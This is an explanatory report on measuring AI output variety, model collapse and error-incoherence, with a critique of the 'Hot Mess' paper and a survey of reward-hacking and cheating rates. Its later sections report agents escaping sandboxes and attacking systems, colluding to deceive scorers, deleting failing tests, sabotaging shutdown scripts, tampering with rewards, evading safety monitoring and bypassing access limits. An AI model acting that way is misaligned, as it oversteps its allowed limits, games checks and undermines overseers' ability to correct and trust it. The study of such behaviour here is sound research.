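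Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the answer occurs in its group. If six of eight attempts give one correct answer and two give another, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for the common answer and 4 for the rare one. Training then leads to probabilities proportional to the original rewards, so two answers scoring 1.0 and 0.9 end up with about 53% and 47%. This is useful when the scores are close, but an answer scoring only 0.5 would also keep a large share. On a simple grid game with four equally good goals, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one goal, while the modified version reached all four.

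*Diverse Preference Optimization* chooses training pairs to increase variety. From a pool of the model's attempts, it pairs the most unusual response that is good enough with the most common one that is poor, and trains the model to prefer the first. When both methods generated new examples during training, the people invented by the resulting model were up to 45.6% more varied than those from standard DPO.

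*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to play six numbered roles. Each role is rewarded for how much its answer differs from the most similar answer by another role, provided it passes a quality threshold. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Its variety score on open-ended tasks was 0.482, against 0.274 for Diverse Preference Optimization. Some of that lead is expected, because training rewarded a very similar measure.

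| Method | Suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a list | A finished model | Long lists can lower quality |
| Fine-tuning on varied human answers | Imitating a known population | Needs enough representative data |
| Separate entropy weight | Preserving differences of opinion | Also preserves rating errors |
| MARA | Many equally good answers | Spreads probability to bad answers if the reward is wrong |
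| Reward divided by frequency | Short answers that software can match | Mediocre answers keep a large share |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | Teams that already use DPO | Depends on how they define "unusual" |
| Numbered roles | Switching between one answer and many | Training needs several answers and extra safeguards |

Numbered roles have a practical advantage for a general assistant because the model gives its ordinary answer when there is no role number. For example, a question about Einstein's birthday gets one date instead of six.

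### Model collapse over generations

Model collapse can occur without any reward or human preference, because a finite sample of the previous model's outputs always misses some of what that model can produce.

Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model trains on 1,000 texts written by its predecessor. Even if the models copy the proportions in their data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of those texts mentions the disease. If that happens, the next model doesn't learn about the disease, and no later model can learn about it from its predecessor's output. With 10,000 texts, the chance of losing the disease in one generation falls to 0.005%, but the risk recurs with every generation.

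Common cases fade much more slowly. For a model that copies the proportions in $n$ samples, the average error is zero and the variance term in Skobelev and colleagues' formula is $(1-C)/n$. The probability that two texts differ is therefore multiplied on average by $1-1/n$ in each generation. With 1,000 texts, it falls by only 0.1% in a generation, while the chance that the disease will disappear in that generation is 37%. An overall measure of variety can thus barely change in the early stage, so a test made up of rare cases is a better check.

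Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on text generated by the previous model. Later models lost rare content and produced increasingly strange text. The models deteriorated much less when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each generation's training set.

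The experiment is best read as a warning only against discarding all human text, which developers rarely do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the outcome changes if new synthetic data is added to the old data instead of replacing it.

A simple case shows why. Let each model estimate one average from $n$ data points and then generate $n$ new points around its estimate. If the new points replace the old ones, every generation adds a fresh sampling error of the same size, and after $k$ generations the variance of the estimate is $k\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single point. If all the data accumulates, the new points make up only $1/k$ of the total at generation $k$, so the new error counts for $1/k$ as much. The variance is then

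$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After 100 generations, replacing the data has multiplied the variance by 100, while accumulating it has multiplied the variance by 1.6. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for linear regression and saw the same contrast in language and image models.

However, accumulation requires ever more training data. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan et al., 2025) also tested models trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data and found that they deteriorated slowly instead of breaking down. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) found that, in a regression setting, even a small fixed share of flawed synthetic data eventually stopped larger datasets from improving the model. Keeping real data can therefore prevent runaway decline but still leave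 a model worse than one trained on real data alone.

The guarantee for accumulation also assumes that each model samples faithfully from what it has learned, which a model with mode collapse does not do. If every generation raised its predecessor's probabilities to the power 1.2 and trained only on the result, a 60/40 split would reach about 92/8 after ten generations, however large the samples. Training on the output of post-trained models is therefore likely to introduce this bias as well as sampling error.

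Recent results suggest that the choice of synthetic data strongly affects the trained model. The Olmo 3 Think model lost 62% of its variety in one round of training on two teachers' outputs. In *Verbalized Sampling*, training on 1,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4.1 wrote in response to ordinary prompts lowered a 4-billion-weight model's average test score from 40.7% to 34.5%. When GPT-4.1 wrote the questions with verbalized sampling, the score rose to 45.5%. In Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments, enough human data brought overly uniform models close to human variety. These studies cover a single round of training, so they don't show what happens after ten.

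## Measuring whether errors are inconsistent or systematic

Repeated sampling shows how much a model's answers vary, and can also show whether its errors are systematic or change between attempts. Statisticians have long used bias-variance decomposition to measure how much each kind contributes to the error.

### Splitting the error on one task

Suppose a model attempts the same programming task many times, and its code passes a unit test (a small program that checks the code) on 70% of attempts. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the target is 1 and the average score is 0.7.

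- The error is the average squared distance from the target: $0.7 \times 0^2 + 0.3 \times 1^2 = 0.30$.
- The squared bias is the squared distance between the target and the average score: $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the average score: $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$.

The squared bias and the variance add up to the error. Error-incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is $0.21/0.30 = 0.7$.

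It is no coincidence that this equals the pass rate. For a test with pass rate $p$,

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

For a single pass/fail outcome, error-incoherence therefore equals the pass rate. A test that passes 95% of the time scores 0.95 and one that passes 5% of the time scores 0.05, though both have the same variance. Comparing two such tests by this ratio always makes the easier one look more incoherent.

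Over a set of tests, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. If the average pass rate is $\bar p$ and the pass rates have a variance of $s^2$ across equally weighted tests, the ratio is

$$\bar p - \frac{s^2}{1-\bar p}$$

The ratio is 0.5 when two tests each pass half the time, but 0 when one always passes and the other always fails, even though the average pass rate is the same. With several tests, the ratio therefore adds information beyond the average pass rate. But it can never exceed that average, which makes it hard to compare across tasks of different difficulty.

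*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests dividing the variance by the largest variance possible at the same accuracy. Two tests that each pass 90% of the time would get the same score as two that each pass 50% of the time, because the outcomes in both pairs are as unpredictable as their average pass rate allows. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates a pass rate for every task and also considers the chance that several attempts all succeed. With four attempts, that chance is 6% for a test that passes half the time, but it averages 50% across a pair in which one test always passes and the other always fails.

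All these measures need enough attempts per test. In the 70% example, where the variance is 0.21, the estimate would average 0.14 with three attempts and 0.203 with 30. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question because they found that averages over a whole set of questions changed little beyond about that number. Estimates for individual questions can still be unreliable.

### Multiple-choice answers

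Options such as B and D have no natural average, so Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version of the decomposition based on KL divergence. Each attempt $f$ gives every option a probability. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities and rescaling the result to add up to 1 gives a central answer $\bar f$. If $y$ is the correct option,

$$\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}[\ln f(y)]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{-\ln \bar f(y)}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(\bar f\,\|\,f)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

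Suppose a model choosing between two options assigns a probability of 80% to the correct one on one attempt and 50% on the next. In the central answer, the correct option has a probability of two-thirds. The error is 0.458, of which 0.405 is squared bias and 0.053 is variance, so error-incoherence is about 0.11.

The measure behaves strangely when each attempt is just a letter. The chosen option then counts as 100% and the others as almost zero, and averaging the logarithms gives nearly all the probability to the most common answer. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out the consequence. If $p_{\text{right}}$ is the share of attempts that are correct and $p_{\text{top}}$ is the share that give the most common answer,

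$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{1-p_{\text{top}}}{1-p_{\text{right}}}$$

Whenever the most common answer is correct, the ratio is close to 1, even if the model rarely gets the question wrong. The table shows the paper's examples with nine attempts at a question. The last column shows the Brier version, which uses ordinary squared distances, for the same counts.

| Correct answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | KL version | Brier version |
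|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

On both versions, a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine counts as more incoherent than one whose answers are evenly spread. Hägele and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking the leading commercial models to give a probability for each option, and they report similar trends with single-letter answers.

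### The 2023 essay behind the experiments

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who later worked on the Hot Mess paper, set out its central idea in a 2023 essay. His "hot mess theory" holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He doubted the assumption, made in many arguments about catastrophic risk, that a superintelligent AI would pursue one goal more consistently than any person or institution does, because humans are apparently the cleverest animals and constantly undermine their own plans.

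To test the theory, he had volunteers list 60 animals, well-known people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, without being told the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

This was a survey of opinions, and the six judges disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot and pointed out that behaviour can look incoherent when observers don't understand the plan behind it. He also noted that an entity could become more effective while becoming less coherent. If its capability grows tenfold while the share it applies consistently falls from 80% to 40%, its effective capability still grows fivefold. The survey justified running experiments, but it is very weak evidence about how AI systems fail.

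### The Hot Mess experiments

*The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026) used repeated sampling instead of opinions. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all with reasoning switched on. They also trained their own small models.

| Task | Source of variation | Result as reasoning or action sequences got longer |
|---|---|---|
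| GPQA (difficult science questions) | Random sampling and different example questions in the prompt | Error-incoherence rose |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | The same | Error-incoherence rose |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems) | Random sampling | Error-incoherence rose with the number of actions |
| Safety questions with fixed options | Random sampling | Error-incoherence rose, with more noise |
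| Open-ended safety questions | Random sampling | Answers became more varied, with a few exceptions |
| Synthetic optimiser | Different starting points | Error-incoherence rose with each step |

The open-ended safety questions had no defined correct answer, so the researchers could measure only the variance between embeddings of the responses. For the questions with fixed options, they counted the safe answer as correct, but their detailed plots leave out question sets with no noticeable trend. They also chose the question about disconnection, on which Sonnet 4 kept switching between two options, because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

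### Longer reasoning

On questions where the models reasoned for longer, they made more errors, and their error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) was higher. The variance itself must therefore have been higher too. Lower accuracy can't explain the rise in error-incoherence, because it would normally reduce it.

Some of the variance on SWE-bench may come from the test's message and time limits. An attempt that reached 250 messages or one hour counted as making no changes to the software, and long tasks were presumably more likely to reach those limits on some attempts.

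A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, argued that the trend was obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes, while there is no reason to expect deliberate pursuit of a wrong goal to increase with difficulty.

Hägele and colleagues had partly addressed this by comparing attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median amount of reasoning, and those at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, which differences in difficulty between questions can't explain.

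The pattern has other possible explanations. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, in which case the pattern comes from the questions and would appear with almost any model. An attempt may also run long because the model is already confused.

The experiments with reasoning budgets support this last possibility. When models could reason for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused inconsistency, a larger budget should have increased it. Length still correlates with inconsistency, so an unusually long attempt is a warning sign, but cutting the reasoning short would not necessarily make the model more reliable.

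*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related pattern within single attempts. Among agents that failed, 0.43% of those with the least dense reasoning contradicted themselves, compared with 1.89% of those with the densest. But the correlation was only 0.04, so this adds little support.

### Model size

The results on model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent, but on the hardest questions the ratio rose slightly and noisily with size. The ratio also rose on the hardest questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. According to the critique, Gemma 3's ratio fell in the other four difficulty groups.

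In the discussion that followed, one of the researchers replied that two of the three lines of evidence, the survey and the synthetic optimiser, showed a robust increase with intelligence. The survey should carry very little weight here, and the optimiser result also has problems.

Graham and colleagues make a stronger objection. Suppose a small model answers five of ten questions correctly on 90% of attempts and always gives the same wrong answer to the other five. A large model answers all ten correctly on 98% of attempts.

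| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that are wrong | 55% | 2% |
| Attempts that differ from the model's usual answer | 5% | 2% |
| Error-incoherence (KL version) | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The large model changes its answer less often but has a far higher ratio, because it no longer makes the small model's consistent mistakes.

Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the original data. They compared the smallest and largest models in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on the hardest fifth of MMLU questions. They used four other measures, including how often two samples disagreed and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. All four were lower for the largest model in every family, and the same was true on GPQA.

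The results therefore show only that, on some sets of hard questions, systematic error falls faster than variance as models get larger, so variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error. They do not support the broader claim that larger models behave less consistently.

#### The synthetic optimiser

The clearest increase with model size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights to imitate an optimiser minimising a bowl-shaped loss with four variables. Each model received its current position as a string of digits, output the next step, and repeated this from the new position for up to 2,048 steps.

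Larger models ended closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

According to the critique, the small models were biased because they lacked ability. They left the correct path and stalled, which does not mean that they were moving toward a different target. A commenter replied that the faster fall in bias is still some evidence that models learn the right target first.

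That evidence is weak because the training data contained only one objective, which left the models no wrong goal to learn. The models also used greedy decoding, so the variance came from different starting points and is not the same quantity as the variance between repeated attempts at one question.

### Averaging several attempts

Averaging answers reduces the inconsistent part of the error. Hägele and colleagues took 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while bias stayed the same.

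If the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, averaging seven attempts cuts the variance to 0.03. The total error falls from 0.30 to 0.12, and error-incoherence falls from 0.7 to 0.25. Most of the remaining error is systematic, so further averaging helps less and less.

Averaging several attempts works for answers to questions, but it is often impractical for agents because it can't undo an action such as deleting a database. Other ways of correcting errors during an attempt might also reduce the variance, but Hägele and colleagues tested only averaging and reasoning budgets.

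### Badly specified rewards

Hägele and colleagues also give a reason why their results might not apply to reward hacking. They divide the bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The "mesa" part is the model's average departure from its training objective, and the "spec" part is the difference between that objective and what the developers wanted. The researchers believe the spec part was negligible in their tasks, where the correct answers and unit tests were good measures of success.

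Suppose instead that a model is rewarded for passing tests and learns to delete the failing ones on every attempt. It makes no errors by the reward's measure, but it fails every time to do what the developers intended, so its error-incoherence relative to their intention is 0. A more capable model would only fail this way more reliably.

Hägele and colleagues therefore worry that badly specified objectives would dominate the error as models improve. Their experiments do not show how often real training runs produce reward hacking. The paper is best read as an argument for more work on reward hacking, which they make explicitly in the abstract.

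### Whether the ratio says anything about harm

In the critique's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but according to the critique, that is no reason to conclude that the model will not coherently pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by the same measure.

One of the researchers accepted the point about the broken model but thought the first case would be much better. If such a model pursued a goal it had not been trained to pursue, that goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time.

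This is a fair reply for harms that require many copies to cooperate or one copy to persist for weeks. It does not apply to a single disastrous command, which requires no consistency. Higher error-incoherence also doesn't imply less systematic error. If the squared bias stays at 0.01 while the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.09, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A useful report would give the bias and variance separately, along with how serious the errors were.

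### Deceptive models

Another objection in the critique is that the paper rules out deceptive models by assumption. Such models behave well under observation so they can pursue another goal later. The researcher replied that deception fits the framework, because a deceptive model would consistently achieve an outcome its developers did not want, which would appear as bias.

A hidden aim would appear as bias only if the test gave the model an opportunity to act on it and the model did so. Suppose a model behaves well during every evaluation, apart from random slips on 2% of attempts. Its measured bias would be close to zero and its error-incoherence close to 1, even if it always behaved badly after deployment. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about models that can recognise a test and have a reason to hide their aims.

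A commenter defending the paper argued that a capable model with a wrong goal should normally be consistent, because it would know the best action and have no reason to choose at random. A reply noted that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move a third of the time, and would look extremely inconsistent if its moves were sampled one at a time. Low variance is therefore a plausible sign that a model is pursuing a goal competently, but a model with high variance could be doing so too.

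### Several causes behind one number

Two agents can have the same error-incoherence for different reasons. One may lose track of an instruction that appeared thousands of tokens earlier. Another may not look up something it needs, or may resolve a conflict between two rules differently each time. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help only the agent that had lost track of it, so rerunning failed attempts with changes like this could help separate the causes.

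Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanisms. In reply to the critique, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" has other meanings the paper did not study, such as whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured.

Graham and colleagues add two causes that need not involve incoherence. A question may be ambiguous, or a model may have no preference between the options. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, but largely stopped doing so when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. In another case, GPT-4o had seemed to have unstable preferences between the citizens of different countries, but it chose a neutral option every time when it was offered one.

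To reduce both problems, they wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The sixteen models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged only 1.06 effective positions per question.

Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow, often harmful data were much less consistent. When asked who it was, one model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers. Its average score corresponds to about 2.4 effective positions. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, but because the models are so inconsistent, a high rate of harmful answers from one of them is poor evidence of a stable harmful goal.

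This test is designed to count only glaring contradictions, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. The questions also favour ordinary chat models, because their developers trained them to give many of the clear answers. Even so, the results suggest that some of the variance in other tests comes from the questions.

### The measure-zero argument

Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent behaviour. A language model is a dynamical system: each state determines, perhaps with some randomness, what comes next. They argue that systems that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems. In the same sense, a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5.

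According to the critique, the same argument would imply that language models can't write grammatical English or do arithmetic, because systems that do these things also have measure zero. Yet language models do both. Training does not pick a system at random, and developers put a great deal of effort into making models that can solve hard problems over long periods.

One of the researchers agreed about grammar and arithmetic, and said this was the point, because almost every useful property takes hard work to build in. The researcher added that companies work to reduce total error but make no meaningful effort to control how it divides into bias and variance.

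With that concession, the argument no longer supports either side. Pursuing the right goal is at least as special a property as pursuing a goal at all, so the argument gives no reason to expect training to achieve the first more easily than the second. Only measurements of trained models can show which kind of error shrinks faster.

### The forecast of industrial accidents

The paper's most ambitious conclusion is a forecast. The abstract suggests that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The accompanying blog post gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

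In the discussion, one of the researchers conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence. In another reply, a team member apologised for the blog post, which they had written much more hastily than the paper.

The revised post by Hägele and colleagues is more careful than the original, which said that larger scale "doesn't imply supercoherence". It refers only to the coherence of errors and calls its relationship with intelligence inconsistent. It describes the finding on long tasks as the most robust. It still presents the results as evidence for the accident forecast, although it now calls them "a piece of evidence".

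The team kept the forecast. One researcher argued that trends in loss often extend from toy systems to large models, so measured trends should predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. That is a good reason to keep measuring, but the best-supported trend concerns the length of reasoning within existing models. Extending it to superintelligence also assumes that such systems will be no better than existing models at noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

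The experiments give reason to expect inconsistent failures from models like those of 2025 on long tasks with clear goals. They offer much less support for the claim that a more capable model is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal, because the tasks gave the models few opportunities to do so. A better test would train models on rewards with known faults, then sample them repeatedly in situations where exploiting the reward and doing the intended task lead to different results.

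## How often training fails incoherently and how often it yields competent misdirected behaviour

The K2-Horizon counts showed that the most frequent kind of failure depends on the unit counted, and even a single event can be counted in several ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. This event could count as one incident, 1,200 misbehaving agents or 70,000 bad outputs.

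### Choosing a unit and classifying the cases

| Unit | Useful for | What the count hides |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Planning time and computing | Failures that engineers repaired along the way |
| Incident | Planning monitoring and staff | How much use passed without an incident |
| Output | Judging everyday reliability | A few serious cases among many harmless ones |
| Released model | Choosing a model | How often each model fails |

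After choosing a unit, researchers have to classify each case. If the behaviour persists when they repeat the attempt, the next step is to change the circumstances. Suppose an agent passes its tests by deleting the ones that fail, and researchers move the tests to a folder it can't modify. An agent acting out of habit would only try to delete them and fail, whereas one that finds another way to fool the scorer is showing competent misdirected behaviour.

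Verma's two series of runs, described earlier, are an example of counting failures by run. Six of the 11 runs (five search agents and six coding agents) ended in entropy collapse or explosion. An exploded policy that writes gibberish fails incoherently. A collapsed policy gives nearly the same output every time, so it belongs with the systematic failures without a goal, although people who divide failures into only "incoherent" and "misdirected" would probably call it incoherent. The proportion can't be generalised to other training because each run was an attempt to fix the one before it.

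### Sorting a catalogue of failures

Verma also lists 21 kinds of failure in reinforcement learning and distillation, numbered F1 to F21. The table sorts them by cause. The last column marks those in which reward rises while real performance falls, or repetition increases the reward.

| Cause | Entries | Misleading reward |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule or its settings | F1 entropy collapse; F3 bias towards long answers; F5 exploding probability ratios in mixture-of-experts models; F6 drift from the reference model; F13 late collapse; F14 wrong clipping limit; F15 loss of variety in a distilled model | F6 |
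| Tasks or reward | F2 no differences in reward; F4 repetition | F4 |
| Text handling | F9 mismatched tokenizers; F10 training on text returned by tools; F12 mismatched chat templates | F12 |
| Low-precision numbers | F17 noisy teacher probabilities; F18 corrupted attention memory; F19 extreme ratios from a compressed sampler; F20 NaN errors in a compressed model; F21 wrong choice of experts | None |
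| Computing resources | F7 idle processors; F8 memory leak; F11 full disk; F16 slow sampling | None |

Only three of the 21 entries have a misleading reward, and not all of those show competent misdirected behaviour. In F12, the model may be improving at the intended task in the training layout and failing only in the evaluation layout, in which case using the same template for both would fix the problem. In F4, the model exploits the scoring by repeating phrases, which takes very little skill.

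F6 is the best candidate for competent misdirected behaviour. A weak KL penalty lets the policy move far from its starting point, and the reward rises while the evaluation score falls. Someone would have to read the outputs to tell whether the policy had learned a skilful trick or just a narrow habit. Timing helps separate F6 from F12, since Verma dates the drift to steps 100–300 and the template problem to the first step.

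The catalogue counts kinds of failure, not how often each one happened. Verma mentions one run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, but such a run adds at most one entry, as does a full disk. The count also depends on where the practitioner looked. The last four entries come from deliberate tests of compressed models and number formats for sampling, and equally close testing of rewards would probably have found more reward problems.

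Verma's advice to budget 20–30% extra for failed runs is closer to an estimate of how often runs fail, but it comes from the same practitioner's small-scale work and covers every cause of failure.

### Cheating rates in tests

Tests that give agents a chance to cheat provide the most direct figures for misdirected behaviour. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

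The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences could be. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so a model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would average 0.8%.

As with pass rates, an average doesn't show how consistently a model cheats. A model with a cheating rate of 60% might cheat every time in 15 scenarios and never in the other ten, or it might cheat in three of every five runs in all 25. The first pattern would suggest that something about those 15 scenarios reliably triggers cheating. The second would be much less consistent, even if each cheat was skilful. So a cheating rate can't simply be counted as a rate of coherent misbehaviour.

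Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, as well as tampering with the scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent may have taken a shortcut and concealed it, or made a careless mistake and never noticed.

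*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, July 2026) reports cheating in all of the UK AI Security Institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string in a simulated system while following explicit rules. All five models tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. Sampling error at 14.1% is about three percentage points either way, so the exact order of the models is uncertain.

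A configuration error made one of those tests impossible to complete. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. This is good evidence of misdirected competence, because the model worked around an obstacle. Some models also submitted guessed answers. The institute counted this as cheating, but guessing doesn't require the same skill. The institute warns that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive.

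Circumstances can affect how often agents cheat as much as the choice of model does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

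The effect also carried over to a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, where 70% of agents cheated if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A single cheating rate for the model would hide these differences. Agents that share their work also should not be counted as independent cases. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so one early cheat could account for many later ones.

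### How training produces misdirected competence

A model can learn to competently pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In training, the CoinRun agent from the opening section received as much reward for running right as for seeking the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as an example of a model that produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

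CoinRun shows that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal, but the measured failure rate depends on where the test puts the coin. An agent that always runs to the end of the level looks perfect if the coin is there, and fails almost every time if the coin is somewhere it never passes. We can't use that rate to estimate how often other training runs fail this way without knowing how often two goals that training rewarded equally call for different actions in real tasks.

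In reward hacking, by contrast, the scoring itself rewards the wrong behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments (tasks with their software and scoring) that were open to reward hacking. Models had already exploited some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found the weaknesses in others.

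In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree.

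The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that the added training caused the change. The variety of methods also fits competent misdirected behaviour much better than a fixed habit. But the experiment can't show how often this happens, because Anthropic chose the environments for their faults. Anthropic flagged just over 10% of the environments in its ordinary mix, for problems that included broken tasks and configuration errors as well as reward hacking. Training several models on mixes with 1%, 5% and 10% hackable environments would be more useful for estimating the risk in a normal run.

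An earlier incident shows that one run can fail in more than one way. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, which looks like a habit carried over from tasks that did have one. It also earned reward intended for honesty by adding many disclaimers, which is a clearer case of exploiting the scoring. All of this would count as one rollback in a tally of incidents and may not appear at all in a tally of released models.

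### Incidents on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups cases from tests and internal use into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
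- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Using link shorteners is a good example of misdirected competence, since the model met a restriction and found another route to the same page. Submitting a form, however, could be a simple error of judgement. Some cases involved US government websites, but Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

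An incident rate can change enormously depending on what is counted as an opportunity for an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found no others of similar severity, so the rate across the wider set was about one per 120 million.

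Both rates are correct for the transcripts they cover. The lower rate is calculated from a huge number of transcripts in which no such incident could have happened, so it would be a poor estimate of the risk in the next security test with an open internet connection.

The same problem affects figures for individual outputs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. In a separate test that began from prepared text in a coding session, the model took destructive actions 18–25% of the time. Most ordinary completions give the model little reason to get around a restriction, but the test was designed to draw out bad behaviour.

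User reports add cases that laboratories would not see. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports from public posts and sorted them with a language model. Each report can have several labels, and 43.4% are labelled as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% severe harm.

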